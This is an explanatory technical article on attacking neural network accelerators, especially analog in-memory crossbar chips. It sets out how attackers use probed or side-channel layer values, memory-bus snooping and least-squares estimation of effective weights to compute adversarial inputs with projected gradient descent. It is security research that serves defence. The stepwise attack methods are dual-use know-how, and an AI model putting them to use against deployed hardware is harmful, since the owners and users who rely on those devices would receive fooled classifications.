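# Attacks on neural networks that use measured internal values of the accelerator running them

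## Accelerators, gradients and adversarial inputs

A neural network accelerator is a chip built to run neural networks, mostly by multiplying matrices by vectors. Many such chips perform only inference, which means applying a trained network to new inputs. An ordinary user supplies an input and receives an answer, but someone who holds the device, or has privileged access to the software that drives it, may also be able to record the numbers that pass between the network's layers, the chip's power draw, or the electromagnetic field it radiates. An attacker can try to use such measurements to build a copy of the network on an ordinary computer, and then use the copy to compute adversarial inputs, which are inputs with small, deliberately chosen changes that make the network on the chip give a wrong answer. Lammie, Büchel and colleagues (2024), in *The Inherent Adversarial Robustness of Analog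 In-Memory Computing*, carried out this kind of attack on an experimental IBM chip that computes with analog currents. Most other work on extracting a network from its hardware concerns digital chips.

### The arithmetic of a layer

Papernot, Jha and colleagues (2016), in *Practical Black-Box Attacks against Machine Learning*, describe a deep network as a series of functions nested inside one another, each with its own weights. In the plainest case, layer $l$ multiplies its input vector by a matrix of weights, adds a fixed vector (the bias) and applies a nonlinear function to every number in the result:

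$$z_l = W_l\,a_{l-1} + b_l, \qquad a_l = \sigma(z_l)$$

Here $a_0 = x$ is the input to the network, e.g. the pixels of an image, $W_l$ is the weight matrix, $b_l$ the bias and $\sigma$ the nonlinearity. $\sigma$ is often the rectified linear unit (ReLU), which keeps positive numbers and replaces negative ones with zero. Without a nonlinearity, any stack of layers would reduce to a single layer. Convolutional layers, which slide a small filter across an image, fit the same scheme because hardware can compute them as a series of matrix-vector products. In a classifier, the last layer produces one score per class (a logit), and the class with the highest score is the answer. The layer values are the inputs and outputs of all the layers during one inference.

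A digital accelerator computes $z_l$ by ordinary multiplication and addition. Applying an $N \times N$ matrix takes $N^2$ multiplications, many of them in parallel, and the weights have to be moved from memory to the arithmetic units. Karfakis and Gupta (2026), in *Enabling Retraining-Free Accurate Inference in Analog Compute in Memory Accelerators*, point out that moving the weights can take more time and energy than the arithmetic. Digital chips often store numbers at low precision (the digital accelerator that Lammie and colleagues modelled for comparison has 4-bit weights and 8-bit layer values), but they typically keep the running sums in wide registers. The same input also normally gives the same output every time, so an attacker who knows the weights and the rounding rules can predict every layer value.

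### The crossbar

Analog in-memory computing avoids the traffic by multiplying in the place where the weights are stored. The circuit is a crossbar, a grid of horizontal and vertical wires with a memory device at each crossing. Each device has a conductance that the operator can set, and this conductance stands for a weight. To multiply, the chip applies the input vector as voltages on the rows. By Ohm's law, the device at row $i$ and column $j$ passes a current equal to voltage times conductance, $V_i G_{ij}$. By Kirchhoff's current law, the currents that flow into a column wire add up:

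$$I_j = \sum_i V_i\,G_{ij}$$

If a column has two devices with conductances of 50 and 20 microsiemens, and their rows are at 0.2 and 0.1 volts, the devices pass 10 and 2 microamperes. The column delivers their sum, 12 microamperes, which is the dot product of the voltages and the conductances. All columns do this at once, so the whole matrix-vector product takes one step. Mannocci, Larelli and colleagues (2026) stress this in their comparison with digital processors in *Achieving high precision in analog in-memory computing systems*.

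A conductance cannot be negative, whereas weights can. Designers commonly store a signed weight as the difference between two conductances, $G^+ - G^-$, and subtract one current from the other. (The alternative is to add a constant offset to every conductance and take its contribution out afterwards.)

A digital-to-analog converter (DAC) at the array's input turns each number into a voltage or a pulse of a certain length, and an analog-to-digital converter (ADC) at its output turns each column current back into a number. Precise ADCs take up a lot of area and energy, so designers tend to choose coarse ones, which round the result and clip whatever exceeds their range. A matrix too large for one array is split across several, and digital logic adds up their converted partial results. IBM's chip has 64 cores, each with an array of 256 by 256 cells, for a total of 4,194,304 weights. In the set-up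 of Lammie and colleagues, operations other than the matrix products run in ordinary floating-point arithmetic, so layer values exist as plain numbers before and after every array.

The currents are never quite those of the formula. Four physical errors matter for what follows:

- Programming error: the conductance written into a device misses the intended value.
- Read noise: the conductance fluctuates at random, so that two identical multiplications give slightly different currents.
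- Drift: the conductance changes with time after programming; in phase-change memory, the technology of the IBM chip, it tends to fall.
- Wire resistance: the metal lines use up part of the voltage (the "IR drop"), so that the devices receive less than the nominal input.

Mannocci and colleagues combine these with the converter errors in one expression, $\tilde{i} = (G + \delta G)(v + \delta v) + \delta i$, where $\delta G$, $\delta v$ and $\delta i$ are the errors in conductances, input voltages and output currents. They also distinguish fixed errors, such as a device programmed to the wrong value, from errors that change while the chip runs, such as read noise. An attacker can measure a fixed error once but can only average over a fluctuating one.

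An analog chip has target weights, which its designer meant to program, and effective weights, which it computes with after programming error and drift. The effective weights differ even between chips of the same design. Manufacturers can narrow the gap between target and effective weights but have not closed it. *Analogue Phase Change Computational Memory with High Precision Reads* (2026) describes a routine that reprograms devices step by step, with an error tolerance of 1%. In simulations by Karfakis and Gupta of a resistive memory array with 6-bit ADCs, one day after programming, the image classifier ViT-B/16 fell from 84.5% accuracy to 37.4%. Changing how the array represented weights and inputs raised accuracy to 82.9%. On the IBM chip, a network that Lammie and colleagues had trained to tolerate noise reached 84.31% on CIFAR-10, a standard set of small colour images in ten classes,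 against 88.42% for the original network in software. Errors of this size leave the chip usable, but it does not compute exactly the function its designer specified.

### Adversarial inputs and how to find them

Andriushchenko, Croce and colleagues (2019), in *Square Attack*, give a definition that most of the work on accelerators follows. Let $f_k(x)$ be the score that a classifier gives to class $k$, and let $y$ be the correct class of an image $x$. An image $\hat{x}$ is adversarial for $x$ if

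$$\arg\max_k f_k(\hat{x}) \neq y \quad \text{and} \quad \|\hat{x} - x\|_p \leq \epsilon,$$

and if its pixels stay within the valid range. The number $\epsilon$ is the attacker's budget. The norm $p$ fixes how the budget is counted: with $p = \infty$, which is the usual choice here, no pixel value may change by more than $\epsilon$, e.g. 8/255 on a scale from 0 to 1. An attacker may also aim for a particular wrong class. Papernot and colleagues show a photograph of a stop sign, altered in a way that people do not notice, which a network classifies as a yield sign.

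Researchers measure an attack's success in two ways. Adversarial accuracy is the share of attacked inputs that the network still classifies correctly. The adversarial success rate, which Lammie and colleagues prefer, is the share of correctly classified clean inputs that the network misclassifies once they are attacked. The second measure is fairer on analog hardware, because a noisy chip gets some clean images wrong even without an attack.

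Finding $\hat{x}$ is an optimisation problem. The attacker picks a loss $L$, a number that is large when the network gives the correct class a low score, and looks for the permitted image with the largest loss. Projected gradient descent (PGD), in the form studied by Mądry, Makelov and colleagues (2017), in *Towards Deep Learning Models Resistant to Adversarial Attacks*, does this in small steps:

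$$x^{t+1} = \Pi_{x+S}\big(x^t + \alpha\,\mathrm{sgn}(\nabla_x L(\theta, x^t, y))\big)$$

The image after $t$ steps is $x^t$, and $\theta$ is the weights and biases. The gradient $\nabla_x L$ gives how fast the loss rises as each input number increases, $\mathrm{sgn}$ keeps only the sign of each entry, and $\alpha$ is the step size. $S$ is the set of permitted changes, and the projection $\Pi_{x+S}$ moves the result back to the nearest permitted image. For $p = \infty$, this means clipping every pixel to within $\epsilon$ of its original value. The procedure increases the loss, and is called "descent" because it descends the negative loss. The older fast gradient sign method takes a single step of size $\epsilon$.

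Such small changes work because their effects add up across the whole image. To a first approximation, one step raises the loss by $\alpha$ times the sum of the absolute values of the gradient's entries, and even a CIFAR-10 image, at 32 by 32 pixels in three colours, has 3,072 entries. Mądry and colleagues ran PGD from 100,000 random starting points around each of several images and found that the final losses were similar. Based on this, they conjectured that no other attack relying on gradients alone would do much better. Later papers use PGD as the standard test.

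Two attacks that recur in the hardware literature, Square and OnePixel, need no gradient. Square, by Andriushchenko and colleagues, changes the colour of a randomly placed square, keeps the change if it improves the loss computed from the class scores, and repeats this with smaller and smaller squares. OnePixel, from *One Pixel Attack for Fooling Deep Neural Networks* (Su, Vargas and Sakurai, 2017), evolves a population of 400 candidates, each a pixel position and a colour, and replaces a parent with its new candidate whenever the class probabilities favour the new one. Both attacks need many runs of the network. OnePixel may need up to 100 generations, or about 40,000 runs for one image, and Square allows 10,000 in its standard setting. By comparison, Roy, Chakraborty and colleagues (2020) run PGD, which uses gradients, for 30 steps in *On the Intrinsic Robustness of NVM Crossbars Against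 Adversarial Attacks*.

### What a gradient requires

PGD is cheap only for somebody who can compute $\nabla_x L$. The chain rule of calculus shows what goes into it. Write $\delta_l$ for the derivative of the loss with respect to $z_l$, the numbers that enter the nonlinearity of layer $l$, and suppose that the loss compares the final scores $z_n$ with the correct class. Then

$$\delta_n = \frac{\partial L}{\partial z_n}, \qquad \delta_l = \sigma'(z_l) \odot \big(W_{l+1}^{\top}\,\delta_{l+1}\big), \qquad \nabla_x L = W_1^{\top}\,\delta_1$$

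where $\odot$ multiplies two vectors entry by entry and $\top$ swaps the rows and columns of a matrix. The calculation starts from the output scores and works back to the input. At each layer it needs the weights $W_l$, and at each nonlinearity it needs the slope $\sigma'$ at the point $z_l$ where the network evaluated it. For ReLU the slope is 1 if $z_l$ was positive and 0 if it was negative, so the attacker has to know which units were on and which were off. The biases do not appear, except through their effect on $z_l$.

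A toy network shows why measured internal values matter on analog hardware. The inputs are 1 and 1.1. Unit A has weights 1 and −1, unit B has weights 2 and 1, both use ReLU, and the output score is 3 times A plus 0.5 times B. In exact arithmetic, A receives −0.1 and is off, B receives 3.1 and is on, and the gradient of the score with respect to the inputs is (1, 0.5). Suppose an error in the crossbar raises the value at A from −0.1 to +0.05. A is then on, and the gradient becomes (4, −2.5). An attacker who wants to raise the score and relies on exact arithmetic will increase the second input, but on the chip that change lowers the score.

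Computing the gradient on the chip would require multiplying by the transposed matrices, which on a crossbar means driving the columns and reading the rows. Roy and colleagues note that crossbar hardware designed for inference does not support this. Chips designed for training might, but Rasch, Carta and colleagues (2024), in *Fast and robust analog in-memory deep neural network training*, observe that training on analog arrays has received much less attention than inference. The attacker could estimate the gradient from outputs alone by slightly changing one input value at a time and measuring how the scores change. For a CIFAR-10 image, this takes 3,072 extra runs per step, or more than 92,000 for a 30-step PGD attack, and read noise can easily hide the effect of such a small change.

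### Surrogate models and transfer

An attacker can get around this with a surrogate model, a differentiable stand-in for the deployed network that runs on the attacker's own computer. The attacker computes gradients on the surrogate, uses them to build an adversarial input, and presents that input to the deployed network. If the deployed network misclassifies it too, the attack has transferred. *Transferability in Machine Learning* (2016) reports that adversarial inputs often transfer between models with different architectures or training sets, provided both models learned the same task.

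Papernot and colleagues demonstrated this against commercial services of the time. They sent inputs they had made to a classifier hosted by the company MetaMind, trained a surrogate on the labels it returned, and computed adversarial inputs on the surrogate. MetaMind's network misclassified 84.24% of them. The researchers explain this by the two models drawing similar boundaries between the classes, and they found that the gradients of the surrogate and target were correlated.

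The surrogate's gradient only needs to correlate with the target's, because PGD uses only the signs of the gradient. If $g$ is the target's gradient and the attacker moves each input entry by $\alpha$ along the sign of the surrogate's gradient, the target's loss changes by roughly $\alpha$ times the sum of $|g_i|$ over the entries where the signs agree, minus the same sum over the entries where they disagree. A surrogate can have the wrong sign at thousands of pixels where $|g_i|$ is small and still produce a working attack, as long as it has the right sign at most of the large entries. The errors do weaken the attack, though. A CIFAR-10 network that Mądry and colleagues had hardened against attacks kept 46% accuracy when the attacker used its true gradients, and more than 64% against transferred and other black-box attacks.

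The quality of a surrogate depends on what its builder knows. *Emerging Threats and Countermeasures in Neuromorphic Systems* (Sorrentino, Picek and colleagues, 2026) makes the usual distinction between black-box attackers, who have only inputs and outputs, gray-box attackers, who have some of the internals, and white-box attackers, who know the whole system. On an analog chip, even the designer's weight file is an imperfect surrogate, because it holds the target weights, which differ from the chip's effective weights. A non-adaptive attack is computed from that file as if the network ran on exact digital hardware. An attacker who can record layer values can estimate the effective weights and take the state of each nonlinearity from the chip's own run. Those states change as PGD changes the image, so in a hardware-in-the-loop attack the attacker runs a new forward pass on the hardware, or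 on a good model of it, at every step.

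## What the attacker can observe

A customer who uses a product as its maker intended gets none of the layer values that a hardware-in-the-loop attack needs, and often no class scores either. Sorrentino and colleagues point out that device-level studies often report noise or robustness without stating what the attacker knows, can reach or wants. It is then easy to mistake a result about one kind of attacker for a result about another. Sorted by what they observe, attackers fall into five groups:

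| Access | Has to own or reach | Has to know beforehand | Can choose |
|---|---|---|---|
| Final outputs only | An account with the service, or one unit of the product | The input format | The network's inputs |
| Outputs plus total power | The same, plus a meter on the power supply or a built-in power sensor | Which reading belongs to which input | The network's inputs |
| Detailed traces | A position close to the chip and a fast recorder, or a sensor on a shared chip | Roughly what the chip computes and when, plus a leakage model or a copy of the device to learn one from | The network's inputs, often with many repeats |
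| Inputs and outputs of every layer | The wires or bus that carry them, or privileged software | The order of the layers and the number format | The network's inputs |
| Full control of the chip | The chip and its driver software | How the network's layers map onto the arrays | The inputs of the network and of each array, and when to program the weights |

The final output may be only the predicted label or a score for every class. Papernot and colleagues needed only labels to attack MetaMind's classifier, whereas the Square and OnePixel attacks need scores. Total power gives the attacker one more number per inference. A power trace, which records power over the course of the inference, gives thousands. The attacker can sum a trace to get the total but cannot recover the trace from the total. Total power and traces both combine contributions from many parts of the chip, whereas layer values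 are separate numbers.

An attacker with full control can also send any vector into any array. Lammie and colleagues estimated the effective weights this way, running 2,000 matrix-vector products with random inputs on each crossbar. An attacker who can only record layer values is limited to the vectors that real images produce.

### Terms that overlap

"Black-box", "gray-box" and "white-box" describe how much an attacker knows about the model, but authors define the terms differently. In *Physical Side-Channel Attacks on Embedded Neural Networks* (Méndez Real and Salvador, 2021), a black-box attacker does not know the architecture, weights or training data, but can submit arbitrary inputs and see the outputs. An attacker who also records the chip's power draw is still black-box, because the label refers to what the attacker knew at the start. Where the labels also cover what the attacker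 observes, the same attacker is gray-box. Sorrentino and colleagues use "gray-box" for an attacker who has the hardware specifications but not the model's parameters.

The term "white-box" is just as ambiguous for analog hardware. Roy and colleagues apply it even to a non-adaptive attacker, who has every weight of the target network but knows nothing about the errors of the device that runs it.

An attacker who probes a chip's wires reads a value directly, while one who uses a side channel has to infer it. Suppose a layer value of 37 crosses eight parallel wires as binary 00100101. An attacker with a contact on each wire reads 37. An attacker who records the chip's emission may learn only that three of the eight bits were ones, if the signal follows the common leakage model in which its size depends on the number of ones. Fifty-five other eight-bit numbers also have three ones, so this attacker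 needs more evidence to identify the value. The terms can be confusing, because the "probe" in an electromagnetic measurement is an antenna that touches no wire, while the "voltage traces" that Lammie and colleagues mention are recordings of the value-carrying signals themselves.

Layer values are in one respect harder to infer from a side channel than weights. A weight stays the same across inferences, so an attacker can test a guess about it against traces from many different inputs. A layer value changes with the input, so the attacker has to test a guess about it against traces from repeated runs of the same input, and on an analog chip read noise changes the value on each run.

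A passive attacker can do more than listen. Méndez Real and Salvador class an attack as passive as long as the attacker does not influence the device, for example by changing its environment, and they regard submitting chosen inputs as a normal, authorised action. Mohammadi, Hashemi and Mohammadi (2025) write in *Securing Deep Learning Hardware* that active attacks inject faults, manipulate the clock or the voltage, or heat the chip, and often leave detectable traces. By Méndez Real and Salvador's definition, a hardware-in-the-loop attack that only reads values is passive, even though the attacker picks every input based on the previous result. An eavesdropper who can only record other people's inferences cannot do this, and could at best collect enough layer values to estimate the weights and then compute adversarial inputs elsewhere.

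### Two meanings of "hardware-in-the-loop"

Roy and colleagues simulate the hardware instead of using a physical chip. A small neural network, trained on circuit simulations, predicts each crossbar's output currents from its voltages and conductances. They built three crossbar models, which differ in size or device resistance and whose outputs deviate from the ideal by 7%, 14% and 26% on average. Their adaptive attacker runs the forward pass on one of these models, records the layer values, and computes the derivatives as if the multiplications were exact. The attacker's crossbar model may differ from the target's. A mismatch represents an attacker who knows that the target hardware is analog but has the wrong analog technology.

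Lammie and colleagues, whose study *Nature Communications* published in 2025, define the term more strictly: the attacker has full access to the actual chip. Every forward pass ran on that chip, with its own programming errors, read noise and drift. (When they compare scenarios, however, they also write of hardware-in-the-loop attacks on their chip simulation and on the simulated digital accelerator.)

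In the simulated case, the white-box attacker has the exact target weights and needs to find a crossbar model with the right parameters. If the parameters match, the simulation will reproduce the target's layer values, since the simulated target has no manufacturing variation of its own. Roy and colleagues therefore test how much an attacker gains from knowing the technology. On a fabricated chip, the attacker has to estimate the effective weights of that particular unit, so Lammie and colleagues test how much an attacker gains from possessing the device.

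Roy and colleagues set out the knowledge of their attackers in a table. "Logits" are the final class scores and "activations" the layer values:

| Attack | Model weights | Logits, exact digital | Activations, exact digital | Crossbar model | Logits, analog | Activations, analog |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Non-adaptive, black-box | No | Yes | No | No | No | No |
| Non-adaptive, white-box | Yes | Yes | Yes | No | No | No |
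| Adaptive, black-box | No | Not applicable | Not applicable | Yes (may not match) | Yes | No |
| Adaptive, white-box | Yes | Not applicable | Not applicable | Yes (may not match) | Yes | Yes |

Two entries are easy to misread. The non-adaptive black-box attacker does not have the secret network's weights but gets class scores from an exact digital version of it. This makes sense only if the owner also runs the network on ordinary hardware that the attacker can query, or if the attacker had access to the network before it went onto the analog chip. The "yes" under analog activations for the adaptive white-box attacker refers to values from the crossbar model the attacker has. If that model does not match the target, the attacker never sees the target's layer values.

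### Borderline cases

An attacker might buy one unit of a product in order to fool another unit of the same design. If the product is digital, both units normally compute the same function, so an input that fools the first will fool the second. Analog units differ in their effective weights, so an attack made on one is probably weaker, but not harmless, on another. Lammie and colleagues computed adversarial inputs on a general simulation of an analog chip, which could not have included that unit's individual programming errors. These inputs still fooled the chip in some cases, though less often than inputs made on the chip itself. The paper concludes that adversarial inputs made for one chip are specific to it and of no use for attacking many chips at the same time, which is a stronger claim than these measurements suggest.

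In a profiling attack, the attacker first studies a copy of the device that they fully control to learn how each internal value shows up in the signal, and then applies this knowledge to traces from the target. The attacker still needs access to the target to record its emissions.

A tenant on a shared cloud FPGA (a reprogrammable chip that a provider may divide among customers) may be able to record the chip's power draw without physical access, through sensors that software can read. Méndez Real and Salvador use "remote" only for attacks like this, which make a physical measurement from software. Mohammadi and colleagues use it for any attack that works through software alone, including those that monitor a shared cache. They cite a remote power attack on cloud FPGAs that recovered a neural network's private inputs. The five kinds of access are not strictly nested, because the tenant has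 detailed traces but may be unable to see outputs or choose inputs. If the victim runs a public service, the tenant can also become its customer and send chosen inputs, but the corresponding traces are useful only if those requests run on the shared chip.

Some attacks need class scores that the product never displays. A camera or a car, for example, may only act on the winning class. The software literature counts Square and OnePixel as black-box attacks because many services return scores along with the answer. Lammie and colleagues, who call OnePixel "semi black-box", acknowledge that getting the scores out of an analog chip takes circuit measurements and considerable knowledge of the hardware. An attack that needs only final outputs in a software test may therefore require traces or a probe on a real device. Boundary attacks need only labels, so they avoid this problem.

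### Assumed and demonstrated access

The two crossbar studies disagree about whether an outsider can obtain layer values. Roy and colleagues describe the outputs of the internal crossbars as "practically inaccessible" to third parties, including attackers. Lammie and colleagues write that in a practical setting an attacker could probe the voltages or use a side channel. They did neither in their study, where the software that ran the network on their chip saved the inputs of each layer and the final scores. They add that some designs may offer no direct signal to measure, so an attacker would have to infer the values from other signals and the attack would be less effective.

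Replacing that software with instruments would take a lot of work. A network that fills the IBM chip uses 64 arrays with a total of 16,384 row inputs and 16,384 column outputs, all inside a circuit made in a 14-nanometre process. An attacker using physical contacts would need to reach the lines that feed the converters, or a shared connection that carries the values. An attacker who relies on emissions would find the effects of hundreds of values mixed in a single measurement, because an array processes all its rows and columns in the same step.

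An ordinary processor handles values more or less one at a time. *When Side-Channel Attacks Break the Black-Box Property of Embedded Artificial Intelligence* (Coqueret, Sentieys et al., 2023) demonstrates a small version of the whole attack on such a device. The target was a microcontroller that classified handwritten digits with an 8-bit network and did not reveal its class scores. The researchers first trained another neural network to recognise score values in the processor's electromagnetic signal, using 1.9 million traces from a copy of the device on which they could set the scores. They then recorded the target's signal while it converted its ten scores into probabilities, and recovered all ten scores from five traces of the same input.

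They then passed the recovered scores to an attack called ZOO, which estimates the gradient by changing the input slightly and comparing the scores. At up to 10,000 iterations per image and five traces per iteration, one adversarial input can take 50,000 traces. For comparison, they also trained a surrogate with the same architecture as the target on labels the device had returned. Of the adversarial inputs made on the surrogate, 56.61% also fooled the device. All of the adversarial inputs ZOO produced from the measured scores did so, but Coqueret and Sentieys acknowledge that this follows from the method, since ZOO works on the target directly and any input it produces has already fooled it. ZOO sometimes ran out of iterations without finding an adversarial input. It also changed the images more than the surrogate attack did (an average distance of 7.54 against 5.80).

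The experiment shows that physical measurement can recover hidden values accurately enough to guide an attack. However, it recovered only the last layer's output, on a chip that is not an accelerator, and under favorable conditions. The researchers had added a signal marking the start of the relevant computation, though they consider that moment easy to find without it, and they knew which software framework the device used. They assume an attacker who can get physical access to the device, such as a member of the accelerator's design team or an insider at a company that hosts such hardware.

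*LeftoverLocals* (Sorensen and Khlaaf, 2024) shows that an attacker can read layer values from a running accelerator without any physical measurement. Graphics processors from AMD, Apple and Qualcomm did not clear a small, fast memory region between programs, so one program could read what another on the same machine had left there. On an AMD card, this flaw leaked about 181 megabytes while a language model with 7 billion parameters answered a query. The leaked data included the entire input of the model's last layer. Sorensen and Khlaaf identified which publicly available model was running, then multiplied the leaked input by the last layer's weights from the public copy to reconstruct the answer the other user was reading.

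This gives the attacker direct access to exact values, but it requires a software flaw, which some of the vendors had begun to patch by early 2024, and the attacker must already have the model. Sorensen and Khlaaf used the values to eavesdrop. The values would have helped little in computing adversarial inputs, because anyone with the weights of a network on digital hardware can calculate its layer values anyway. The same leak would be far more useful on an analog chip. Lammie and colleagues assume that the attacker can obtain the inputs of every layer during the inference for which the attacker wants a gradient, and neither experiment supplied these.

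### Intercepting a bus

Layer values are easier to reach once they leave the chip. An accelerator that lacks room for a layer's results writes them to external memory and reads them back later, and each transfer crosses a bus. *YAVIN* (2026), which describes a design for secure computing in memory, lists bus probing, tampering, and cold-boot extraction as the physical dangers to data outside the processor. In cold-boot extraction, the attacker recovers what remains in the memory chips after a restart or loss of power.

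If the traffic is not encrypted, an interceptor can read the values directly and needs no leakage model. Encryption hides the values but may still reveal which addresses the accelerator uses and when. Mohammadi and colleagues cite an attack on an accelerator for image classifiers that worked out an encrypted model's architecture and parameters from its pattern of memory accesses. *Revealing CNN Architectures via Side-Channel Analysis in Dataflow-based Inference Accelerators* (2023) mentions another attack that recovered a network's architecture by watching memory accesses on the bus of a graphics processor. According to *Blueprint, Bootstrap, and Bridge* (2025), research from 2020 and 2021 reconstructed models by snooping on memory buses and on PCIe, the standard link between a processor and its accelerator. These attacks aimed to steal the model, which may be enough for an adversarial attack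 on a digital accelerator, since the attacker can compute gradients from the weights.

Data centres have since begun to block this route with confidential computing, in which the hardware encrypts a customer's data and protects it even from the machine's operator. *Benchmarking Confidential Computing Performance on NVIDIA Blackwell GPUs* (2026) describes a system that encrypts traffic over PCIe and NVLink, the connection between graphics processors, and lists layer values among the protected data. The customer verifies this setup using signed reports from the graphics processor and the main processor, which uses Intel's TDX technology.

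Some attacks still work on encrypted buses. *Insecure Despite Proven Updated* (2026) summarises TEE.fail, whose developers probed a current type of memory bus (DDR5) and observed how the encrypted contents changed. From this side channel they obtained a key that TDX uses to certify its reports. A stolen key of this kind is a concern for anyone who relies on a TDX report to trust a confidential graphics processor, but the attack as summarised yielded secrets of the main processor and no layer values.

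For analog accelerators, the values an attacker can intercept depend largely on where the designer puts the operations between the matrix products. The weights stay in the crossbars after programming, so during inference a bus can carry only inputs, layer values and outputs. If another chip applies the nonlinearities, as a host computer might in an experimental set-up, all the layer values travel to it and back, and an attacker could collect them without touching the arrays. A product that runs the whole network on one chip would expose only the network's input and output.

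## From recorded layer values to gradients

Recorded layer values describe one forward pass and determine the slope at every nonlinearity, but the backward calculation of the gradient also needs the weights. Lammie and colleagues first estimate the effective weights from the chip's multiplications. They then insert these estimates and the recorded values into a software copy of the network, and differentiate the copy with ordinary machine-learning software.

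Designers who want to train networks on analog hardware face the same difficulty. *Analog and hybrid computing in the 21st century* (2026) explains that backpropagation, the usual name for this backward calculation, tends to need dedicated analog circuitry, and that mismatches between devices cause errors in the gradients. Computing the layer values and their derivatives digitally reduces these errors but requires converters between each layer and the next. The IBM chip already has converters at every array, so an attacker can move the backward pass to a separate computer without altering the chip.

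### Estimating the effective weights

The designer's file of target weights is an imperfect source for the matrices in the backward calculation, because programming error and drift make the actual weights differ from the targets. An outside attacker may not have the file at all. The file may also predate the last adjustments. The software that Lammie and colleagues use to deploy networks maps the weights, then tunes the input range of each array and the conductance range of each column before programming the devices.

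Büchel, Vasilopoulos and colleagues (2023) explain in *Gradient descent-based programming of analog in-memory computing cores* why reading the devices one at a time works badly. A single device may pass less than a microampere, but the converter on its column has to cover the summed current of 256 rows, so its steps are too coarse to resolve one device. Four of these researchers also worked on the attack study, and their arrays have the same size and technology as the ones in that study.

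Readings of individual devices can also mislead. The programming method of Büchel and colleagues adjusts the devices until the array's products are accurate, whereas the conventional method corrects each device separately. Their method produced more accurate products, even though the individually read conductances were further from their targets. The deviations compensated for small nonlinearities in the array. An attacker who wants to predict products would therefore do better to fit a model to measured products than to individual conductance readings.

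Lammie and colleagues do this with a formula that the IBM group had developed to check its programming. They send $B$ input vectors $x_b$ into an array, record the outputs $\tilde y_b$, and look for the matrix that best accounts for them:

$$\hat G = \arg\min_{G} \sum_{b=1}^{B} \big\| G\,x_b - \tilde y_b \big\|_2$$

Each row of $G$ holds the weights of one output column. The experiment used $B = 2{,}000$ runs for each crossbar of 256 by 256 cells, with inputs drawn from a Gaussian distribution clipped at both ends. These runs produce 512,000 output numbers for the array's 65,536 unknown weights. Each output column depends only on its own weights, so the problem splits into 256 smaller ones, each with 256 unknowns and 2,000 equations.

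Ordinary least squares minimises the squared lengths of the error vectors, whereas this formula adds up the lengths themselves. The difference hardly matters here. An error vector with 256 independent entries has almost the same length in every run (it varies by about 4%), so both criteria give the runs nearly equal weight. The squared version has an explicit solution. If the inputs form the columns of a matrix $X$ and the outputs those of $\tilde Y$, then

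$$\hat G = \tilde Y X^{\top} (X X^{\top})^{-1}$$

### How precise the estimate is

Take a single output column with $n$ weights, and suppose that each run adds a random error of standard deviation $s$ to its output. The covariance matrix of the estimated weights is then $s^2 (XX^{\top})^{-1}$. If the inputs are independent with standard deviation $d$, the diagonal entries of $XX^{\top}$ are close to $B d^2$ and the others are comparatively small, which suggests an error of $s/(d\sqrt{B})$ per weight. This is slightly too optimistic, because the fit uses up part of the data on its $n$ unknowns. For Gaussian inputs the exact average of the inverse matrix leads to

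$$\text{standard error} \approx \frac{s}{d\,\sqrt{B-n-1}}$$

With $B = 2000$ runs and $n = 256$, the error is $0.024\,s/d$, which clipping the inputs changes slightly. Increasing the number of runs to 8,000 roughly halves the error, while reducing it to 300 raises the error to $0.15\,s/d$. With fewer than 256 runs, the data do not determine the weights.

If a typical weight has size $w$, the column's output varies by about $d\,w\sqrt{256} = 16\,d\,w$. If the random error is 5% of that, $s$ equals $0.8\,d\,w$ and the standard error of a weight is about $0.02\,w$, or 2% of a typical weight. The attacker can thus estimate the weights quite well even though the chip adds random error to every product. Slow fluctuations are an exception, because a conductance that fluctuates over minutes barely changes during a quick series of 2,000 products, so the estimate describes its value at that time.

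Driving all rows at once is also more efficient than driving them in turn. With the same 2,000 runs, an attacker who drives one row at a time gets about eight readings of each weight. Even at an input of $3d$, a plausible upper limit for the converter, the standard error would be about $0.12\,s/d$ if the output noise stayed the same. Random inputs to all rows make the standard error five times smaller, because every run contains information about every weight.

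Lammie and colleagues write that an attacker who cannot send vectors into the arrays could apply the same formula to values measured during normal operation, but they did not test this. Such values determine the weights less well than values measured with chosen vectors.

The values are sparse because ReLU produces many zeros. A run in which a row receives zero gives no information about that row's weights, so if a row is active in one run out of ten, only 200 of 2,000 runs help to estimate its weights. Büchel and colleagues also found that the errors in their products tended to grow as the inputs became sparser, because the signal shrank relative to the noise.

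Layer values are also correlated. If two inputs have a correlation of $\rho$, the standard errors of their estimated weights grow by a factor of $1/\sqrt{1-\rho^2}$. For $\rho = 0.95$ this factor is 3.2, so the attacker needs about ten times as many runs to reach the same precision. If two inputs are always equal, the attacker can recover only the sum of their weights.

Neighbouring pixels in a photograph are usually similar, so photographs determine the sum of the weights on two neighbours much better than the difference between them. This is harmless for predicting how the chip will classify ordinary images, because their pixels are correlated in the same way. It matters more for an attack, because an adversarial change may raise one pixel and lower the next, and its effect then depends on the difference. In the first layer, the attacker can solve this by sending images of random noise.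 In deeper layers, the attacker has only indirect influence on the inputs, because the earlier layers produce them.

The number of images needed to collect enough products varies by layer. In the image classifier that Büchel and colleagues ran on their arrays, one image produces 1,024 matrix-vector products in the first convolutional layer, one for each filter position, but only one in the last layer. Collecting 2,000 products therefore takes two images for the first layer and 2,000 for the last. An attacker who has the target weights could use less data by fitting only the deviations from them and keeping the target value wherever the data contain little information.

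### What no weight matrix captures

An array is not exactly linear, so even a perfect estimate of $G$ does not reproduce its output exactly. Büchel and colleagues define the total error as the difference between the chip's output and the product of the input with the target weights. They then use the fitted weights instead and call the remaining difference the nonlinear error, which they attribute mostly to the converters, the wire resistance and other circuitry around the devices.

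With two devices for each sign of a weight and 500 rounds of corrections, the total error fell to the level of the nonlinear error. The target weights then predicted the array's products about as well as the fitted weights did. An attacker who has the designer's file would gain little from estimating the weights of such an array right after programming.

Better programming could make this common. *High-Precision Close-to-Analog Programming of PCM Cells* reports that a new algorithm set phase-change devices to a precision equivalent to 10.55 bits, or about 1,500 distinguishable levels, on an STMicroelectronics prototype that multiplies 512 by 512 matrices. Drift still widens the gap after programming, and an attacker without the designer's file needs the estimate however precise the programming is.

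Even excellent weight estimates don't account for the nonlinear error in the chip's forward pass. The recorded layer values include this error because they are measured on the chip, which is one reason to use them alongside the estimates.

### The proxy graph

The second step turns the weights and layer values into a gradient. Software such as PyTorch can differentiate a network automatically. During a forward pass it keeps a record of all operations and their results (the computational graph), and afterwards it applies the chain rule backwards along this record. Lammie and colleagues build a PyTorch copy of the network, which they call a proxy graph, and replace the results in its record with the chip's. One round of the attack goes as follows:

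1. Run the current image on the chip, and store the input of every layer and the final class scores.
2. Pass a random input through the copy, so that PyTorch sets up the computational graph.
3. Overwrite the copy's weights with the estimated weights, its layer inputs with the stored ones, and its class scores with the chip's scores.
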